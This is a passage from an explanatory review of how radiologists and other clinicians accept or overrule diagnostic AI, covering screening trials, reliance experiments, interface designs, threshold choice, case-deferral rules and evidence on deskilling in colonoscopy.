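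The researchers replaced their planned analysis with one that estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag. It gave most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. In this analysis, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers and led to 37.4 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 cancers and 38.3 recalls without it. Adjusting for age, breast density and other factors did not change the gain in detection. The method cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for using or not using the AI, such as a radiologist switching viewers because an image looked odd. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

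### Flags that arrive after two radiologists

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes four screening sites in Hungary where rejecting the AI was a separate step, which makes rejections easier to count. Two radiologists first read each mammogram without AI. If they decided against a recall but the AI, a commercial system called Mia, flagged the images, another radiologist looked at the marked regions and decided whether to recall the woman. These arbitrators were very experienced and read about 25,000 examinations a year.

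| | Extended pilot, 2021 | Live use, July 2022 to January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| AI flags after two normal readings | 1,024 | 1,186 |
| Women recalled | 22 | 48 |
| Cancers found | 13 | 11 |

The arbitrators rejected 98% of the flags in the pilot and 96% in live use. Most of these rejections must have been right, since two radiologists had already found nothing in the same images. But the study appeared less than a year after the last examinations, too early for many missed cancers to be detected, so the number of wrong rejections is unknown.

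In the pilot, the arbitrators recalled fewer than two women for each cancer they found, compared with more than four in live use. Three arbitrators read every flagged case in the pilot, and one of them made the decision after seeing all three opinions, whereas in live use one arbitrator decided alone. The extra opinions may have improved the decisions, but the team had also raised the AI's threshold before live use to reduce the workload, so the two sets of flagged cases differed.

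The threshold affected the amount of overruling far more than the number of cancers found. In a simulation with an even higher threshold, the AI would have flagged 457 of the live-use examinations instead of 1,186. The arbitrators would have rejected over 700 fewer flags and still found 10 of the 11 cancers.

Radiologists in Germany rejected 52% of the AI's alerts, and the Hungarian arbitrators rejected 96% of its flags. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI's flags were correct. About 9% of the German alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 1% of the Hungarian flags, because the German software raised alerts only for the most suspicious examinations and did so before a second reader had necessarily cleared them. The lower rejection rate in Germany therefore does not show that the radiologists there were less critical.

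### Lung clots

Outside breast screening, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) documents in detail how an American hospital system used an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lung. When the AI detects a clot on a CT scan, it moves the scan up the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a preview image and a heatmap. But radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived.

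The AI flagged 10.7% of the 53,880 scans for which it gave a result. Radiologists rejected about 16% of these flags and diagnosed a clot in just under 2% of the scans that the AI had cleared. The two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common, at 1.7% and 1.6% of all scans, because the AI cleared far more scans than it flagged.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year but only about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right. They may also have stopped checking carefully, or have worried about being blamed for missing a clot that the AI had found. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider all of these explanations but cannot decide between them, because they have no independent record of which patients had clots and so do not know how many rejections were right before or after the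 fall.

Follow-up scans are weak evidence of whether radiologists were right to overrule the AI. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, both radiologist and AI found no clot in 54% of the second scans. When a radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, both found a clot in 31% of the second scans. These percentages are consistent with groups of about 48 and 26 patients, out of nearly 36,000, and these patients are not typical, because doctors also repeat scans on patients who worry them. A clean second scan does not prove that the first diagnosis was wrong, since doctors treat clots with blood thinners and a clot can dissolve. Even where the radiologist and the AI had agreed on a clot, they agreed on one again in only 36% of second scans.

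Radiologists appear to differ widely in how often they reject the AI's flags. In the fifth year after the AI's introduction, the median radiologist rejected none, while those near the top of the range rejected about half. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because the median radiologist in the AI period read only 5.4 of these scans a month, which means about seven flags a year at the AI's usual rate. With so few flags, a radiologist who rejects three or four may be no more sceptical than a colleague who happened to reject none.

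Radiologists who reject an AI's flags equally often may do so for different reasons. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used mouse movements to measure how often each radiologist hovered over the AI's preview image. Radiologists who hovered least, for about 8% of alerts, rejected 19% of flags, as did those who hovered most, for about 45% of alerts. Those in between, who hovered over about a quarter of the previews, rejected only 9%. The researchers suggest that the first group ignored the AI, while the group that hovered most checked its evidence and found reasons to disagree. A hospital that monitored only the rejection rate could not distinguish these two groups.

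The paper describes patient mortality as roughly unchanged after the AI's introduction, but its figures show 30-day mortality rising from 4.3% to 5.1%. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency patients, so a simple comparison of the two periods cannot show either that the AI caused harm or that it was safe.

### What the Swedish trial measured

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, which avoided the problem of radiologists choosing when to use AI. In the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination, and the software marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their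 main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled round.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to count any rate up to 20% higher as "non-inferior", so the trial met its goal without showing that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

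Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from those additional cancers. Based on the published figures, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and there were 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some of the additional cancers might have grown slowly and done no harm if left undetected, although the AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of an aggressive type.

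The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so these results are good evidence for using the two together, but they do not show that the radiologists were right when they overruled the AI. Measuring the effect of overruling would require comparing the decisions of radiologists using AI with the AI's own decisions.

In the hypothetical group of 10,000 women, the AI flags 54 of the 60 cancers. Suppose ordinary double reading finds 44 cancers and radiologists with AI find 48, which is close to the sensitivities in the trial. Radiologists with AI then find four more cancers than double reading does, but they overrule the AI on at least six cancers that it flagged, and on more than six if they also find some that it missed. At a specificity of 98.5%, they recall 149 healthy women, while the AI flags 497, so 348 women are spared a needless recall. If the overrulings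 lose exactly six cancers, whether they improve the results depends on k, and the break-even value is 348/6, or 58.

The trial also used the AI both to decide how many radiologists would read an examination and to show them marks and scores that influenced what they noticed, so either could account for the additional cancers. The researchers could learn more about overruling by checking which of the 82 interval cancers the AI had marked at screening. Radiologists would have dismissed those marks, probably wrongly, while any unmarked cancers would have been missed by both the AI and the radiologists.

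### Does a clinician with AI do better than the AI alone?

Experiments can make the comparison that MASAI could not. The best-known summary, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, though an earlier version of the paper adds that they did better than people without AI. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination tended to do worse when the AI was stronger and better when the person was, as one would expect if people overrule a good AI too often or on the wrong cases. It also did worse on tasks that required a decision, as reading a mammogram does, than on tasks such as writing.

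These experiments are now several years old, and their results vary more than the average suggests. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the pooled studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect. The review is therefore stronger evidence that adding a person to a good AI does not automatically improve results than that it generally worsens them.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on radiologists. They paid 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients, sometimes with an AI's probability for each finding and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. They judged the answers against those of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI dates from 2019, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current products, but the findings on how radiologists used it may stay relevant for longer.

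On two broad categories of abnormality, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. Perfectly combining its probabilities with a radiologist's would have raised the AUC to 0.88. The radiologists moved their answers about 18% of the way towards the AI's, but on average their answers became no more accurate. Most of them would have agreed with the experts more closely by copying the AI. The clinical history improved their accuracy, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

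On average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists benefited from the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and did worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also benefited when they had been unsure themselves, but would have done better to ignore the AI when they were already confident that a finding was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

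log(odds with AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without AI)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the number by which it should multiply the odds of disease. The weight a radiologist gives to that evidence is b, and the weight they give to their own opinion is d. A perfect reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1, and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new. The radiologists gave about the right weight to their own opinion (d close to 1) but too little to the AI's evidence (b below 1). They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

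For example, suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks disease is as likely as not. The AI's score, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by 6. But the AI has mostly reacted to the same shadow, so only a factor of 2 is new, and the correct odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. If she treats the score as independent evidence, she arrives at 6 to 1, or 86%. If she also gives it only half its weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies the odds by the square root of 6 and arrives at 71%, which is nearly right. Now suppose the AI has detected something she did not see, so the whole factor of 6 is new. The correct probability is then 86%, but she still arrives at 71%. Because she gives the score the same weight whether or not it adds new information, she will tend to overrule the AI when it has most to add.

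The AI's advice can make radiologists worse because of the double counting. Giving the AI too little weight would only make its advice less useful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from their model that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

Their standard for a correct answer was itself the opinion of five radiologists, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The results also depend on which findings are counted. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) used the same data but looked at all 15 findings for which the AI gave a prediction, including many rare ones. Across these findings, the radiologists were right 90.1% of the time alone and 90.6% with AI, so the AI removed about one error in 19.

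### Which radiologists benefit?

The benefit of AI assistance varies widely between radiologists and is hard to predict. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 of the radiologists from the same experiment. When judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the radiologist who gained most from AI came 5.6 points closer to the experts' probability on a 100-point scale, and the one who lost most moved 8.9 points further away. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would gain, but the accuracy of the AI's own predictions did, as the experiments with wrong advice would suggest.

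Yu and colleagues found that weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI either. They measured each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another. When they used the same patients for both, a strong but false relationship appeared, because a radiologist who happens to have a bad day without AI will look weak and will probably do better next time with or without help. Other studies that report large gains for weak readers may contain the same error if they measured skill and improvement on the same images.

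After taking radiologists' confidence into account, Martin found that among those with similar accuracy, the ones whose average confidence matched their accuracy gained more from AI. This makes sense, because a radiologist who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when to defer to the AI. Among radiologists whose confidence was equally realistic, the less accurate gained more. Gains differed by only about half a percentage point for a typical difference between radiologists in either respect, and Martin found no clear link with confidence in several alternative analyses.

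More recent reviews have not settled whether AI generally helps clinicians. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* pooled studies of a three-dimensional form of mammography and found that using AI did not significantly improve the performance of junior or senior radiologists. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025, most of which reported benefits. But the studies usually measured short-term performance on a task, and few tracked patient outcomes.

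The experiments may also underestimate what people can learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and found that most never told participants whether their decisions had been right. The studies that did had somewhat better results, though few experiments have tested this directly. Radiologists who reject an alert in screening similarly don't find out whether they were right, unless someone tells them years later how the case turned out.

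## Which ways of working help clinicians overrule the AI correctly?

Overruling an AI improves results only if clinicians pick the cases it gets wrong. Hospitals can try to help them do this by changing when the AI's answer appears, how much effort it takes to accept it, what gets recorded, how often the AI raises a flag, and which images clinicians see. Researchers have tested most of these changes, but often with small groups or people who are not radiologists.

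### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest change is to hide the AI's output until the clinician has recorded an opinion. The clinician then has to search the whole image without a prompt. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one considers, should also favour the clinician's own reading over the AI's.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of working with an AI. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional opinion on every finding before seeing the AI's answers, and could then change their own.

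The radiologists in this group changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional opinions, and when they disagreed with the AI they kept their own answer about 95% of the time. The AI was right about 94% of the findings and the group's final answers were right about 90%, so the radiologists would have done better if they had accepted the AI's answer more often. The table shows their accuracy on the findings that experts are most likely to agree about, where the right answer is most certain.

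| | AI's answer shown at once | Own opinion first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Reading first lowered accuracy by about two points when the AI was right and raised it by about four when the AI was wrong. If these small differences are real, reading first raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. A department might still prefer reading first if the errors it prevents are more harmful than the ones it causes.

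Reading first did not take measurably longer. The median times in the two groups were 139 and 152 seconds per image, and individuals varied widely. But the radiologists who read first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists can easily disregard advice that arrives after they have finished an analysis, because reopening it takes effort.

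Clinicians do not always keep to an opinion they have recorded, however. In the Milan experiment with altered BI-RADS grades, radiologists abandoned a correct first reading for a wrong AI recommendation about a third of the time. One possible reason is that a first reading records the radiologist's decision but not how sure she was. If she hesitated between two neighbouring grades, she has little reason to keep her choice when the AI proposes the other one.

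The extra time may also depend on the task. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. The specialists could see the AI's marks either from the start or only afterwards, as a check. Checking afterwards produced more accurate counts but took longer, and most of the specialists preferred to have help from the start.

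According to Conti, radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial also read each examination first without the AI's marks and then with them, so this order is at least compatible with good results in a large programme. Reading without the marks first also leaves evidence that the radiologist looked independently, which could matter if a patient later sues.

### Interfaces that force reflection

A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that interrupts a quick decision and makes the user think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. Users had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The 199 participants were lay people who looked at photographs of meals and had to find and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters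 of the meals. The table shows how often participants identified it.

| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI's suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| AI with a forcing function | 57% | 27% |

Forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers on meals the AI got wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing. This implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points on meals the AI got right, because participants also rejected some good advice. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly.

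Participants found the forcing interfaces more complex, and these interfaces mostly helped people who said they enjoy mental effort. Participants handled the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a department that asked its staff to choose between designs might end up with one that makes errors harder to catch.

How far these results apply to radiologists is uncertain. A 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to a day of 100 mammograms. In German screening, the median reading time for an examination without any AI message was also 30 seconds. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) says more generally that delaying the AI's findings, or having clinicians verify them independently, reduces the efficiency AI could offer.

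Forcing people to think for themselves can also backfire. In an experiment in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to write their own answer to a question before seeing the AI's. This did not reduce the harm from the AI's errors, and participants relied on the AI more once they no longer had to write first, perhaps because the extra work had tired them. The paper recommends using forcing only when the AI is not highly confident. Buçinca and colleagues also favour using it in a small fraction of cases, where it is likely to improve the decision.

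The German screening alert is already selective in this way, and it interrupted radiologists in fewer than 1% of examinations read with AI. But such an alert cannot help when the AI confidently scores a cancer as normal, because the alert will not appear.

### Keeping the AI's answer on file

Clinicians may also hesitate to overrule an AI if its answer stays in the patient's file, where a lawyer could find it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested this by having radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read without AI in the first round, then with results they believed came from three different AI programs. The researchers had chosen all the AI results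 themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

In one round, the experimenter said the AI's results would be saved, and in another, that they would be deleted. In the last round, the results would again be saved, and a box marked any area the AI classified as suspicious. The table gives error rates for the X-rays with wrong AI results.

| | False alarms by radiologists (8 healthy patients whom the AI called abnormal) | Cancers missed by radiologists (4 that the AI called normal) |
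|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result saved | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result saved, with box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Radiologists followed the AI's errors somewhat more often when they thought its results would stay on file. Bernstein and colleagues presume that agreeing with the AI seems safer when a disagreement would be on record. The difference was statistically significant only for false alarms, and at 5.5 percentage points it amounts to only about two of the 40 readings in each round (five radiologists each read eight X-rays). The AI's wrong results harmed the readings far more than keeping them on file did. The effect of keeping results on file may be larger in a hospital, because these radiologists knew that no patient could sue them.

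The boxes seem to have reduced missed cancers in images that had no box because the AI had called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the suspicious images saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the others. Practice could also explain the reduction, because the round with boxes always came last.

Deleting the AI's output is quick, but it destroys the evidence a department would need to find out whether its radiologists overrule the AI well.

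### Knowing how reliable the AI is

Trust calibration means matching a user's trust in a system to its reliability. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, asked 20 physicians to diagnose 20 patients from written histories, without images. Each history came with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half of the physicians also had to say, for each patient, whether they thought the list contained the right diagnosis. These physicians diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the physicians who were not asked, a difference that could be due to chance.

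The physicians judged the lists poorly. The right diagnosis was on the list for half of the patients, but the physicians thought it was there in 151 of their 200 answers. They were right in 87 of the 100 answers where the list contained it and in only 36 of the 100 where it didn't. Being asked to judge the lists may even have raised their trust in the AI. Afterwards they estimated its accuracy at 72.5%, while the other group's estimate of 45% was closer to the truth, though the difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

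Nobody told the physicians how accurate the AI was or whether their judgements were right. The experiment therefore shows that asking clinicians to think about reliability is not enough, but it provides little evidence on whether teaching them to judge it would help. Sakamoto and colleagues cite an earlier drone-simulator experiment in which performance improved when the system warned users that they were trusting it too much.

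Telling clinicians a single performance figure may not help much. The radiologists in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues had heard, correctly, that each program had an AUC above 0.85, and they still followed most of its false alarms. A radiologist can't judge from an AUC how far to trust a particular flag. Knowing how often flags and all-clears are right at the department's own threshold would be more useful. A radiologist would also want to know which kinds of cancer the AI tends to miss, so she can decide where to look when it shows no marks.

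### Choosing the threshold

The threshold determines how often radiologists have anything to overrule. Suppose a department lowers it, so that sensitivity rises from 90% to 95% and specificity falls from 95% to 90%. In the hypothetical group of 10,000 women, the AI then flags 57 cancers instead of 54, and 994 healthy women instead of 497. If each of the 500 extra flags adds about 70 seconds of reading, as in German screening, they would take nearly ten hours in total, although weaker flags may be quicker to dismiss.

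The benefit of flagging three more cancers could also disappear if radiologists accepted a slightly smaller share of the true flags. If they accepted 90% at the old threshold, they would find about 49 of the cancers. If the additional false alarms made them accept only 85% at the new one, they would find about 48, so spending the ten hours would not help them find more cancers.

The position of the threshold also influences readers directly. In the experiment with veterinary radiologists, a red triangle appeared beside any finding that the AI rated at least 60% likely. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20% of findings that the AI rated between 55% and 59%, but 48% of those between 60% and 65%. The small difference in score can hardly justify that jump. Among radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's answers, the shares were 25% and 40%.

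A department can't simply adopt a threshold that worked elsewhere. In an evaluation of Google's mammography classifier at two London services, even the thresholds that Kelly and colleagues chose from each service's own older mammograms were too low. One cause was probably new equipment. In the team's earlier data, the classifier flagged 10.9% of examinations from a newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% from an older model by the same manufacturer. The human readers had also changed, and recalled fewer healthy women than before.

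The team's rule was that the AI should flag at most 2 percentage points more women than the first human reader recalled. After the team raised the thresholds, the gap was exactly 2 points at one service but still 5.3 points at the other, above the limit.

Kelly and colleagues monitored the AI's flags because the women's outcomes were not yet known, and the two services found only 73 cancers in total during the study. The flag rate shows when a threshold is too low, but it is almost useless for detecting missed cancers. If the AI began to miss 12 of the 60 cancers among 10,000 women instead of 6, its flags would fall from 551 to 545, a drop too small to notice.

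Time savings also look smaller when they include the work of overruling. In the team's simulation of an AI as second reader, the number of ordinary readings fell by nearly half, but total reading time fell by only 32% because there were more arbitrations. The published totals imply that the researchers counted each arbitration as five ordinary readings.

The best threshold may depend on the readers too. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of retinal photographs, suggests pairing readers who seldom report disease with a highly sensitive AI, and using a more specific AI where false alarms are the greater concern. It adds that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them.

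Clinicians who overrule an AI well may still not make up for a badly chosen threshold. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI rather than a radiologist. But final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because its threshold produced too many false alarms.

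### Deciding which cases the AI answers

Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their experiment with chest X-rays that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. This requires a rule for dividing the cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes CoDoC, a system published in 2023 that bases its rule on the confidence scores of an existing classifier.

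To build such a rule, developers collect past cases for which they have the AI's score, a clinician's reading and the confirmed diagnosis. They compare how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score level. They then set the score ranges in which the AI's answer will stand for new images and the range in which a clinician will decide. The table shows an invented example with 10,000 images.

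| AI's score | Images | AI's errors | Clinicians' errors | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 8,000 | 40 | 160 | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 1,500 | 300 | 150 | Clinician |
| Above 0.8 | 500 | 20 | 40 | AI |
| Total | 10,000 | 360 | 350 | |

The AI and the clinicians are about equally accurate overall, but the rule leaves only 210 errors (40 + 150 + 20), and clinicians read only 15% of the images. The gain comes from choosing between the AI and the clinicians before either can influence the other. No clinician sees the AI's advice and then decides whether to follow it, so neither automation bias nor under-reliance can arise.

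The rule can't detect individual mistakes, though. In the 40 errors in the lowest range, the AI was confidently wrong, and no clinician would see those cases. The comparison also depends on the quality of the past cases it uses. If a new scanner shifts the scores, as happened with the mammography machines, images will cross the boundaries because of the scanner. A rule that counts all errors equally would also need adjusting for screening, where a missed cancer is worse than a needless recall.

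Other systems also learn when to defer to a clinician. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) describes one that uses an estimate of the model's uncertainty in this decision. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, it sent 36% of patients to a clinician, compared with 69% for a version without the estimate. Both had the same F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. A system for grading liver scarring on CT scans reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. It worked because radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at early scarring.

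### Separate roles, and images that nobody reads

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol want to organise all of radiology around such divisions, with the AI and the radiologist doing separate parts of the work. Their editorial in *Radiology* argues that blending AI into the radiologist's work has left the field stuck between distrust of AI and dependence on it, according to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025). They base their proposal on evidence that an AI assistant does not always improve diagnosis, as Carey explains in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*.

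One of their models divides cases by complexity and clarity. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, the AI would handle some images, radiologists would handle others, and the two would share the rest. The shared cases would presumably be the ones that are hard to assign, so radiologists would still have to decide when to overrule the AI in the cases where that is most difficult. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar suggests independent bodies might certify such systems. He is waiting for AI that can manage the breadth of a senior resident's work, and says "We're not there yet".

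The most complete separation is for the AI to report normal images without any clinician looking at them. Some screening programmes' rules don't allow this. The NHS Breast Screening Programme, for example, requires two human readers. The Spanish trial and the German modelling suggest that a department could make this change and keep most of the gain in cancer detection, but it would find it hard to check its own results. At one wrong all-clear in 1,575, as in the hypothetical group, a random audit of 1,000 unread mammograms would contain less than one missed cancer on average. If the AI missed cancers twice as often, the audit would contain just over one. The department would have to rely on cancers that appear between screening rounds, and these take years to accumulate.

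Critics also object that removing the easy cases changes the work that remains. If the AI removes 6,000 of the 10,000 women and almost none of the cancers, the share of women on the radiologist's list who have cancer rises from 0.6% to about 1.5%. If it removes everyone it doesn't flag, the share rises to nearly 10%. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this may shift a radiologist's threshold for recall without her noticing. The recall rate she was used to no longer suits the new list.

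Removing easy images from the list could make radiologists quicker to suspect cancer, so that they catch more of it but also recall more healthy women. The remaining images may also be more tiring to read. Specificity did not fall in the MASAI trial, which is reassuring, but a radiologist in that trial still read every examination, including the easy ones.

A department can at least calculate how far clinicians' error rate on referred images could rise before the AI's help stopped reducing total errors. In the invented example, clinicians misread 10% of the 1,500 images that the AI refers to them, a rate taken from when they read all 10,000. If reading only difficult images raised that rate to 15%, total errors would rise from 210 to 285, still fewer than the 350 that clinicians would make on their own. The advantage would disappear at an error rate of about 19%.

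### What a department has to provide

Overruling the AI takes time, and how much depends largely on the threshold for flagging an examination. If each flagged examination takes about 70 seconds longer than an ordinary one, the German alerts add less than a second to the average reading because they are rare. At the 12% flag rate that one London service saw at first, the same delay would add about eight seconds to the average reading. A department that schedules its lists as if AI only saved time would push its radiologists to agree with the AI.

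Disagreeing should take no more steps than agreeing. One veterinary radiologist complained about a wrong flag, saying "it's an extra step to 'ignore' it". Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking for written reasons, or a second radiologist's opinion, when someone disagrees with a confident AI about a critical finding. This could prevent some bad decisions, but if only disagreement requires an explanation, busy radiologists will have another reason to go along with the AI. A button that sends the image to a colleague would be a better compromise, since it lets an unsure radiologist question the AI without proving it wrong.

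The department also needs a log of the AI's output, the software version and threshold, and the radiologist's final decision. If radiologists read first, the log should include their first opinion, which the department would need to calculate their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. This may be a stronger reason for reading first than its small effect on accuracy. The log should record agreement as carefully as disagreement, so that wrongly following the AI is as visible as wrongly overruling it. Otherwise, the log could have the effect that Bernstein and colleagues found. Many services would need new software to keep such a log. Eight of the nine British screening services that Kelly and colleagues interviewed still used paper to organise their reading, and the national computer system could not automatically record the AI's results.

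Finally, radiologists need to learn how their decisions turned out. If they accept a flag and recall the woman, further tests soon show whether she has cancer, but if they reject it, finding out may take years. A department that passes on only the early results will teach its radiologists to reject more flags, because they will hear about every needless recall but hardly ever about a cancer they dismissed. The department therefore has to trace rejected flags through later screening rounds and cancer registries, and pool the results across radiologists. At the German rate, a radiologist who reads 10,000 examinations a year would see about 86 alerts and reject about 45, and the handful of those that turn out to be cancers would be too few to judge one person's skill.

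## Do clinicians keep the skill that overruling requires?

To overrule an AI, a clinician needs to be able to judge the case herself. If long use of AI weakens that ability (deskilling), she will catch fewer errors, however well her department has arranged the work. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while an AI draws boxes around possible polyps on the live video.

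### The Polish colonoscopy study

Colonoscopy suits this research because it has an established measure of a doctor's performance, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so their endoscopists still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after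 that point, when the endoscopists were still getting used to the AI. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which endoscopists found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were 31% lower than before. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and the endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight after. A modest decline in skill might not affect the detection of large growths, which are easier to see, but there were also too few of them to tell.

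A commentary quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called the result the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. Sánchez is more cautious and rates it a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or a weak design that others still have to test.

### What else could explain the fall?

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. The centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra workload could explain the fall. But these figures leave out the screening examinations the centres had stopped doing, so the total workload may have risen much less.

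A more serious possibility is that the patients differed between the two periods. Those in the second period were somewhat younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether the patient was over 60, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks unmeasured differences between the two groups probably remain. She also notes that the study had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what they found.

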